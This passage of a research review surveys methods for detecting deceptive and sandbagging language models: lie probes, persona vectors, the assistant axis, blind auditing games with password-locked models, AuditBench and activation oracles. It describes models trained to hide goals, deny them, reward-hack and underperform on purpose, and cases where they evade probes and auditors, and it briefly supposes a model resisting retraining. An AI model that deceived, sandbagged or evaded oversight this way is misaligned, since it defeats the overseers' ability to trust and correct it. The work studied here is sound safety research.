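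Kumar's better evidence against one universal direction is that the probes transfer poorly. Probes trained on the factual lies scored 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147 on MASK, from the smallest model to the largest. Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the new data didn't help on average. Several directions, each for a different kind of lie, would explain this, although a statistical test found that no component of the honest–deceptive differences stood out from chance.

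The probes might instead detect something that accompanies deception. Kumar tested one candidate, entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Removing its contribution lowered AUROC by at most 0.004, so the probes aren't just detecting entropy.

Another correlate, whether the model had been told to lie, fits the results much better. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but answered correctly. A probe that detected lies should have scored these examples like honest ones. Instead, the probe separated them from honest answers as well as it separated real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 or more in both cases. It was detecting the instruction, whether or not the model followed it. Kumar points out that this could still be useful for monitoring intentions, but it is not evidence that a particular answer is false.

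Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show how a probe can miss available information. They trained a probe on roleplayed deception in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.874 on one insider-trading test, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on a test of deliberate underperformance. They then restricted the probe to principal components that worked well on the new data, using between 8 and 15 on average. The probe was still trained only on roleplay, but its scores on the second and third tests rose to 0.929 and 0.832.

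Choosing those components required labelled lies from the new setting, which an evaluator often won't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe each component and judge whether it was likely to generalise. With the 19 components it rated highest, the two scores were 0.881 and 0.662. This recovers most of the lost accuracy on insider trading but little on underperformance, which matters more for measuring dangerous capabilities. They didn't test whether the model uses any of these components when it lies.

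### Lies that nobody asked for

People don't usually tell a deployed model to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed lies with lies that Llama 3.1 70B told because a scenario gave it an incentive. For each setting, Luikham computed a deception direction, the difference between average activations on deceptive and honest replies. The two directions overlapped substantially but were far from identical, with a cosine of 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions. Identical directions would have a cosine of 1, and random directions about 0.011.

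A probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on instructed lies and 0.981 on spontaneous ones. A probe trained on instructed lies scored at most 0.918 on spontaneous ones. The gap was much larger when the probes had to sort answers into fabrications, omissions and honest replies. The probe trained on instructed lies correctly classified 99.5% of the honest replies but only 16.4% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of the omissions. Most deception research uses instructed lies because they are easy to produce and label, but on this evidence they are less useful as training data than spontaneous lies.

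Luikham also steered the model by subtracting these directions. Subtracting the instructed fabrication direction turned 96.6% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 86.2% for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35% for random directions. The percentages imply a sample of only 29 scenarios, but the difference from random steering is large, so the model's lies depend on something these directions affect.

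The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A probe at that token could barely detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604). A direction can therefore be effective at changing a behaviour even if it comes from a position where the behaviour is almost undetectable, which is another reason to test detection and steering separately.

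### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

Several of these probes scored well below 0.5, meaning that they ranked lies as more honest than honest answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe that decodes the truth can score this low because of how researchers chose its training examples, so a low score does not establish that the model has learned to hide the truth.

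Jayabahu's models play a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the true bit, using only conversations with allies because she trusts the model's answers in those.

With allies, the answer the game prescribes always matches the true bit. Labelling the examples by prescribed answer instead of truth would give the same labels and the same fitted probe, so the researcher can't tell from her data which of the two the probe reads. With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so a probe that reads the prescribed answer will rank the rival conversations in exactly the wrong order for truth.

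For example, here are four conversations with a rival and a probe's scores for them.

| True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Each conversation with a true bit of 1 can be paired with each conversation with a true bit of 0. The true 1 has the higher score in one of the four pairs, so the AUROC for truth is 1/4. For the prescribed answer, the order that counts as correct is reversed in every pair, so the AUROC is 3/4. Whatever the scores, on rival conversations

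AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1.

An AUROC of 0.006 for truth is thus equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and it doesn't by itself show that the activations no longer encode the truth.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. In the final layer, the probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 for truth on rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on a mixture of ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that a linear probe could still recover the true bit.

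The mixed probe had about 700 training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, while the other had about 350. Jayabahu didn't compare the methods with equal amounts of data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. An evaluator who hasn't yet caught a model lying would also have no labelled lies to mix in.

A bigger limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input rather than a belief. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but for the inferred bit it stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models tested on inferred bits lied to rivals reliably, so the experiment didn't reproduce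 the main result in this harder setting.

The result also does not show that the model uses the bit when it lies. Steering Gemma along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested.

The label problem doesn't always invert a probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and in those models the probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Jayabahu also does not claim to explain the 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues found on MASK, where the probes learned from contrasting instructions, a different set-up.

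Those probes have a label problem of their own, because the label records the instruction and not whether the model lied. If honest and dishonest instructions are equally common, the share of examples in which the label matches actual lying is

½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where each d is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. In Kumar's data, the model lied in 59% to 71% of the cases where it had instructions to. If it never lied under the honest instruction, the labels would match actual lying about 80% to 85% of the time. Only when they match every time is it impossible to tell from the labels which one a probe has learned, and Kumar's comparison could tell them apart because they didn't.

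### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare a model under several prompts, or before and after training, and fit a new probe each time. If the scores differ, either the model's activations or the fitted probe may have changed.

Jayabahu used 15 differently worded instructions to tell Llama 3.1 8B how to deal with rivals, with one as the reference and the weights unchanged. A single probe, fitted on the reference wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 for truth on rival conversations under the other 14 wordings. Probes refitted for each of those wordings scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the same conversations, which could wrongly suggest that some wordings made the truth undetectable. For one wording, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080. Both were perfectly accurate on conversations with allies, so the usual check on held-out examples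 did not reveal the refitted probe's failure.

Frozen probes can score lower than refitted ones. When Jayabahu applied probes from the game with a stated bit to the one with an inferred bit, the score fell as low as 0.282 on the trained Gemma model, while refitted probes reached 1.000. An evaluator who reports both scores can at least see when a difference depends on the fitting. Even then, a reassuring score is weak evidence of honesty, because training can leave a probe at chance while the deception continues.

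### Persona vectors

A deception probe scores an answer, whereas Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for directions that correspond to whole character traits, such as being evil or sycophantic (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to extract such a direction.

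The researchers write two sets of instructions, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. The model answers the same questions under both, and a second model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discard incoherent answers and those that didn't follow the instructions. They then average the activations over the words of each remaining answer, average again over answers, and subtract:

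v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

If the average activations at some layer were (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 2) without it, the persona vector would be (2, −1). Steering along this vector should strengthen the trait, and steering against it should weaken the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses almost the same method to find a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5 7B, but takes the difference separately for each question.

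Persona vectors can also track how further training changes a model's character. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors predict and control such changes. An evaluator runs the model on the same prompts before and after training and measures how far the average activation has moved along v.

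*Where is the Mind?* also suggests why narrow training can have such broad effects. Training can in effect add the same vector b to the activations on every input. If b is a multiple of v, this has the same effect as steering the model on every prompt. It may be easier for training to shift the whole character in this way than to teach the model a rule that applies only to code. A constant vector is an idealisation, since real training also changes how a model responds to particular inputs. The more it does so, the less an average shift reveals about any one situation.

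Having a persona vector for a trait is different from having the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints. The model can't follow instructions in the early stages, so the researchers had it continue stories about a character called Alex. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but still steered the finished assistant.

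An ordinary assistant trained to be helpful and harmless still has an "evil" direction in its activations, probably learned from text about villains. This is evidence that the model can represent an evil character and could play one if something pushed it that way. To judge whether the model tends to behave like one, an evaluator has to measure where its activations lie along that direction in ordinary use and check that this position predicts its behavior.

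### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, made that kind of measurement for the helpful character that developers train models to play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B act out 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and pirate, with 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and subtracted the average over roles from the activations of the model acting normally:

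assistant axis = average as the default assistant − average over the other roles.

The axis lay close to the main direction along which the roles differed, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more willing to adopt another identity. Qwen, for instance, invented a birthplace and years of work experience. Steering towards the assistant end made the models more resistant to prompts that use a persona to obtain harmful answers. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

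Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play the user in long conversations. The tested models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it when a user was emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis. Because the position depends largely on what the user has just written, a reading taken during a coding task is weak evidence of where the same model would be in a conversation about grief.

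One experiment tested whether drift away from the assistant leads to harm by putting a model into a role for one turn and then making a harmful request. The model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52. Squared, these correlations mean that position explains about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but distance from that end predicted behavior poorly. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

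The axis is more convincing as a means of control. Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the position and raised any activation that fell below it:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis scaled to length 1. If τ is 5 and an activation has a position of 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and the position becomes 5. An activation at 6 stays as it is. Applied at 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama, this cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

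### A deceptive answer and a lasting disposition

Probes that detect lies can reveal a model's dispositions when the model lies about them. If a model denies having a hidden goal, for example, detecting the lie would show an auditor that the goal exists. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested this with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, a much larger training set than earlier work had used. They target statements that a model believes to be false, so they do not have to establish intent. In the training data, the conversation usually establishes what the model should believe, for example through a tool's output.

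They then applied the probes to eight model organisms, all versions of Qwen3.6 27B trained to pursue a secret goal and deny it. One, for instance, makes up citations when asked about AI safety. For each organism, they compared false denials of its own goal with honest denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight; for two others, it was 0.81 and 0.83. In a separate comparison, two organisms denied the same goal, which only one of them had. The probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995, which nobody could have done from the text.

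These scores come from fairly clear cases, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning and honest denials that it didn't flag. A simpler method also worked about as well as the probe. After a denial, they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the logits for admitting and denying the lie. Across the eight organisms, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, and the probe had 0.908. As with the logic questions in Villuri and colleagues' experiments, much of the information was present in the logits even though the model didn't state it.

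The probe reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on the eighth organism, which was trained to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that the model didn't represent itself as having the goal when they asked. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the underperformance. Their argument is plausible, but it makes the probe hard to fault, since any lie it misses could be explained by saying that the model didn't hold the relevant belief at the time.

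One of the eight organisms illustrates the distinction between an answer and a disposition. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer customers towards renting computer chips from a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when its prompt said that the customer was on an enterprise plan. It behaved like the original model for customers on the free plan, and it denied having the goal to customers on both plans.

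| Customer's plan | AUROC for denials of the hidden goal | Denials caught at a 2% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 0.997 | 94% |
| Free | 0.75 | 2% |

The model had the same weights and the same disposition to promote Bird Labs to enterprise customers in both rows. With the free-plan prompt, the probe flagged its denials no more often than it would flag honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free customers "believes" it has no such goal, so its denial is false but isn't a lie. They conclude that probing can miss a risk entirely if a harmful persona is inactive during the test.

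If an auditor had questioned this model as a free customer, both its answer and the probe reading would have looked honest. Questioning it again with the enterprise prompt would have exposed the goal, but she would have had to guess that the customer's plan mattered.

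## Blind audits of models with hidden behaviour

Researchers who test a probe usually know which answers are deceptive, and this can influence their choices. Natarajan and colleagues, for instance, picked the best of their specialised probes for each test set after seeing the results. An evaluator with an unfamiliar model has no such results, so she must choose a probe, a layer and a cut-off in advance and then decide whether to believe the reading. Blind audits put researchers in the same position. One team prepares models, some with a hidden behaviour, and another team investigates them without knowing what, if anything, is hidden in each one, so it can't adjust its methods to fit the right answer.

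*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind audit of a model trained to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, which researchers call reward hacking, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blinded teams detected the objective. This is good evidence that a careful audit can find a hidden objective. It doesn't show how often the same teams would have reported one in a harmless model, because the model they examined had one.

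### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, led by the UK AI Security Institute, that also included harmless models. Three or four auditors had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

To run such a game, the organisers must know that a model is hiding an ability rather than lacking it. They used password-locked models, which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced in 2024. These models show some capabilities only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task when given the password. A harmless model could score no more than 5 points below the original model on any task in the game.

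The tasks covered common-sense reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model they knew to be harmless, but not with the other four models.

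To win, the auditors had to give every sandbagger an overall probability of sandbagging of at least 90%, and every harmless model one of at most 50%. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

| Model | What it did | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
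| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would classify 2.5 correctly on average. After the first phase, the auditors wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging on most of its tasks.

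The auditors' one success in the first phase, with the model Oak, was partly luck. They correctly suspected Oak of sandbagging on the hacking challenges, with 75% confidence, but were 92% confident that it was also sandbagging on the reasoning tasks, which it wasn't. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence to meet the conditions for winning.

The auditors had done better in an earlier trial game with five simpler models. They caught one of two sandbaggers, were moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the harmless models. The sandbagger they caught sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. In the final game, Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, and the auditors found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

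### Why harmless models looked guilty

The auditors used AI agents to search the transcripts for signs of deliberate failure. One agent concluded that Baobab was sandbagging on the science questions because Baobab's reasoning contained impossible arithmetic and its accuracy was 49.9%. The agent argued that Baobab might have aimed for an accuracy near half to look neither weak nor strong. But a harmless model can also make arithmetic errors and score 49.9%.

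Yew is the clearest case of a false alarm. It computed the same function as the reference model the auditors trusted, but they became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. Its extra layers made it look like a larger model, so the auditors expected it to do better.

Prompting misled the auditors even more. They ran the models with worked examples and with sixteen other system prompts, including apparently irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. They expected a sandbagger to improve much more than a harmless model. But harmless models often improved as much, sometimes after irrelevant prompts, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Different harmless models responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal. The auditors also had too many combinations of prompt, model and task to repeat each test often enough to rule out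 chance.

### A correct reading that the auditors didn't trust

The auditors also trained deception probes on honest and dishonest instructions, much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had. Cedar's scores were higher than the reference model's on many tasks, at both a middle layer and the final layer. No other model had such consistently high scores. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that Cedar's scores were lower when the prompt contained the password, even after they accounted for whether its answers were right. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where scores tended to be higher for games Cedar played correctly.

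The auditors would have made somewhat better predictions in the first phase if they had relied on the probes, but they had good reasons to doubt them. They had checked the probes on held-out examples and on models they had told to underperform. Both checks use deception that somebody asked for, so passing them doesn't show that a probe can detect underperformance a model learned in training. *White Box Control at UK AISI*, an earlier report from the Institute, had also found that its detection methods, including those that use activations, became less accurate with a larger model and harder tasks.

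In Baobab and Oak, double negatives and repeated answer options set off the probes. The auditors noticed this but could not subtract the effect to find out whether any sign of sandbagging remained. Oak's probe also failed one of their checks, because its scores didn't rise when the auditors told Oak to underperform. They were right to ignore this probe, since later analysis found that probes on Oak gave no higher scores when it was sandbagging than when it had the password.

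Maple raised a problem of calibration. Raw probe scores aren't comparable between models, so the auditors judged each model against its own baseline:

adjusted score = score on test questions − score on ordinary conversations.

Suppose a harmless model scores 1.4 on the test questions. It looks deceptive if it scores 0.5 on ordinary conversations, but not if it scores 1.3 on a more varied set of them. Maple's scores looked high compared with those on the small set of conversations the auditors used, but the difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger, more diverse set.

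A good baseline must closely resemble the test but come from conversations in which the model certainly isn't sandbagging. These requirements conflict, because a model that sandbags on science tests may also do so in conversations that resemble them. Its baseline would then be too high and its adjusted score too low.

Two other methods that read activations did no better when Taylor and colleagues tried them after the game. Probes trained specifically on sandbagging detected Cedar on some tasks but not on the reasoning tasks, and never detected Oak. Sparse autoencoders found features related to hedging, refusal and programming errors in both sandbaggers. But the most active feature during tests of the original Llama 3.3 70B, from which the team had made both models, concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. An auditor could easily have mistaken such a feature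 in an unfamiliar model for evidence of sandbagging.

### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the auditors took a transcript of a Claude model solving one problem that the tested model struggled with. They trained the tested model on that transcript repeatedly, tested the versions saved during training, and kept the one with the highest score. For Cedar, the method worked on every task they tried, each time raising its score above what it achieved with the password, so the auditors raised their probability for Cedar from 25% to 96%.

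They ran out of time to do the same with the hacking challenges. They trained Oak on demonstrations of reasoning and programming, and its hacking score didn't change, so they became less suspicious. Taylor and colleagues later found that a single hacking demonstration would have raised the score by about 35 points. Training carried over to other tasks much better for Cedar, which sandbagged broadly. One science transcript raised its score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and by 41 points at tic-tac-toe. Oak's results show that an evaluator can't assume that training on one task will reveal a model that sandbags on another.

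Training on a demonstration also raised some harmless models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the auditors continued to accuse it. The trusted reference model gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves from the transcript.

Keeping the best version probably inflated these gains as well. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, a test of 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points, and the best of ten independent results would be about 8 points too high by luck. The inflation would be smaller for versions tested on the same questions, because their errors are related, but an auditor looking for gains of 10 points still can't ignore it.

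The false alarms matter much less to someone who only wants to know what a model can do. If one demonstration raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and the gain persists on new questions, 50% is the better estimate of its capability whether or not it was sandbagging. A single transcript can't contain the solutions to 78 hacking challenges, so most of a large gain must come from abilities the model already had. However, the gain doesn't measure how much the model was hiding. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, perhaps because the transcript also taught it to use the tools better.

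On this evidence, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the task to remove possible sandbagging, even when nobody can establish that the models were sandbagging. They caution that this may fail for open-ended research, where nobody can write a perfect demonstration, and that copying another model's style may disrupt how a reasoning model thinks. A model that recognised it was being trained could also perform well during training and still underperform elsewhere. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests needs fewer resources and had worked in some earlier studies, but here it raised no model's scores and lowered many.

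### Recovering performance from inside the network

Some researchers have tried to undo sandbagging by disturbing the network, on the theory that underperformance depends on a fragile mechanism. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) added random noise to models' weights and found that the scores of sandbagging models could rise. It called the effect a reliable signal. Taylor and colleagues tested a version of the method after their game. They measured

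improvement ratio = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise.

The ratio averaged 1.094 (with a spread of 0.116) on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 (with a spread of 0.076) on tasks where it was performing normally. At these averages, a score of 40% would rise to about 43.8% if the model was sandbagging and 41.5% if it wasn't. The difference in averages is statistically significant, but if the ratios follow bell curves with these spreads as standard deviations, they correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.66. The ratio was typically around 2 in models that had merely been prompted to underperform. Noise therefore reverses prompted sandbagging far more effectively than trained sandbagging, and a method tested only on prompted models may look much better than it is.

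Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, chose more carefully what to disturb. They asked four models the same questions under honest instructions and under instructions to underperform, and measured which attention heads varied together. Heads that formed a group under honest instructions varied together less when the model was underperforming. This held for all four models and for four ways of dividing heads into groups. Rewording the honest instructions changed how much heads varied together by less than the smallest of these drops.

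They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections within their group. This raised accuracy more than switching off random heads did on average, and under honest instructions it never lowered accuracy by more than 1.25 points. They also used correct examples to train a small adjustment to the selected heads. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, for models told to underperform.

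| Model | No help | Five worked examples in the prompt | Examples, with heads off | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained adjustment to heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 19.4% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 56.1% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 47.1% | 74.5% | 76.8% |

For Llama, switching off attention heads made a nearly useless prompt work fairly well. The trained adjustment beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 1 to 7 points, but its results were much more consistent. Across five runs on Qwen3, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 19 for fine-tuning.

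Results differed for models trained to sandbag. Niyigaba and colleagues tested two password-locked versions of Mistral from *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study of elicitation methods. Ordinary fine-tuning reached at most 39% on one and 21% on the other, while the trained adjustment reached 52% on both. But five worked examples in an ordinary prompt reached 58% and 51%, and switching off heads as well added only about a percentage point. An evaluator could therefore have recovered nearly all of this performance without access to the network's internals. Cedar resisted prompting, so password-locked models evidently vary widely in how hard they are to unlock, and success with one is weak evidence about another.

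Niyigaba and colleagues say their results don't establish a causal link between the connections and the tendency to sandbag. They also knew from the start that every model was underperforming, so the experiments don't show whether an auditor could use the connections to tell Cedar from Yew.

Detection may be easier when a model underperforms far more severely than Oak, which lost 13 points on a single kind of task. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a version of Gemma 2 whose accuracy on multiple-choice questions falls almost to chance unless the prompt contains a trigger. The paper's method detected a very large anomaly in the activations on ordinary multiple-choice questions, without anyone reading the model's answers.

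### AuditBench

Human audits are slow, and the same auditors can't repeat one after learning the answer. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models and one team of auditors, so they couldn't estimate how often any method succeeds. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate.

The models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, two on conversations that demonstrate it and two on documents that describe it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either good responses alone or a stronger method, KTO, that also penalises confessions.

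The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. At the end of each audit, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
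| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

Most of the benefit came from the helper model, which wrote many varied inputs for the tool and returned all the results. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the agent never used it.

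None of the three best tools requires access to activations. Tools that do, including sparse autoencoders, steering and activation oracles, helped only with models trained on documents and then on good responses alone, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference with the matching models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points with models trained with the stronger method against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, none of them trained with the stronger method, which may have contributed to this pattern.

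Tools that read activations sometimes made a large difference. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance prompted it to ask about legislation, and it succeeded in 8 runs. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. With two of the tools that had a helper model, it succeeded in 15 without using activations.

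In other cases, the evidence was available but the agent didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty hindered the agent, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

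These low scores partly reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools. The scoring also does little to penalise a tool that makes the agent suspicious of everything, because every model has a hidden behaviour and the agent may guess ten times. The auditors in the sandbagging game lost mainly because they accused harmless models, a kind of error that AuditBench doesn't measure.

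### Asking a model about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor can ask it in plain English what the activations represent, instead of choosing a label and fitting a probe. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles matched or beat every earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, even though their training included no activations from the altered models they audited.

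*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reached a less favourable conclusion about the publicly released oracles for Qwen3. Their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when pressed for details, the oracles gave confident but made-up answers. Many apparent successes could also be explained by the oracle paraphrasing the surrounding text, which it can recover from an activation because much of its training consists of predicting nearby words. If that text reads like an evasive answer, the oracle may report evasion without detecting anything a reader of the text would miss. As with probes, auditors could check for this by comparing the oracle with a method that uses only the text.

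An oracle can also fail to find the concept that a model is hiding. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies models trained to conceal a particular word, such as "leaf" or "moon". The researchers trained an oracle on each model's activations, expecting it to specialise in that model. An oracle trained on a model that concealed "leaf" was poor at finding "leaf", but an oracle trained on the original model could still recover the word.

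In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, the failing oracle still represented the word internally. A linear probe could decode the word there, and switching off some of the oracle's middle and later layers restored the right answer. The failure therefore lies in how the oracle turns what it represents into words, and the oracle is usually confident when it fails. So an oracle's answer can omit information that is present in both the audited model and the oracle itself. Training an oracle on the suspect model may also worsen the problem, so it is safer to question an oracle trained on the original model as well.

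### Traces left by narrow training

All these audits used models deliberately trained to have a behaviour, usually on data about little else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that such training can make a model's internals unusually easy to interpret.

Their method compares a model before and after training on text that has nothing to do with the training. For each of the first five tokens, they compute

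δ = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

over 10,000 passages of ordinary text. Like a persona vector, δ is a difference between average activations, in this case the constant push that training has added whatever the passage says. They translate δ into words, and they also steer the model with it while it answers ordinary requests.

δ often revealed the subject of the training, though it would have been close to zero or meaningless if training had affected the model only when that subject came up. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, δ translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a physicist and added δ, it wrote about methods for baking cakes. A model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers produced "cat", "kitty" and "tiger".

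Minder and colleagues took readings from the internals of 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model's training had been about. The agent did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general aim of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

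The suspected cause of the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training example shares a subject, the model can reduce its errors by keeping that subject active all the time. Removing this constant push made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text, which supports the explanation. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, but in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

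A developer's ordinary training uses much more varied data, so a concerning behaviour that arises during it might leave no such trace. Success on a narrowly trained model organism may therefore overstate how well the method would work on a commercial model. The method also requires the model from before the training, which an outside auditor may not have. In the sandbagging game, the rules forbade the auditors from trying to identify the models the organisers had started from.

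AuditBench's results fit this explanation. Its document-trained models, which learned from 40,000 documents about a single behaviour, were easier to audit. The harder models learned from conversations, half of which were about other things. But the documents described the behaviour while the conversations demonstrated it, so the mixture of data may not be the main reason for the difference.

Other features of these models could make audits look less effective than they would be in practice. Cedar and Oak learned directly to underperform and may not represent themselves as hiding anything, which would leave a deception probe with little to detect. According to a post about *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the sandbaggers probably weren't different enough from harmless models whose capabilities testers had failed to elicit. A model that had decided for itself to underperform might have to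 reason about when and how to do so, and auditors could look for that reasoning in its text or activations. It might also resist retraining in ways that a password-locked model does not.

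## How operating conditions change performance

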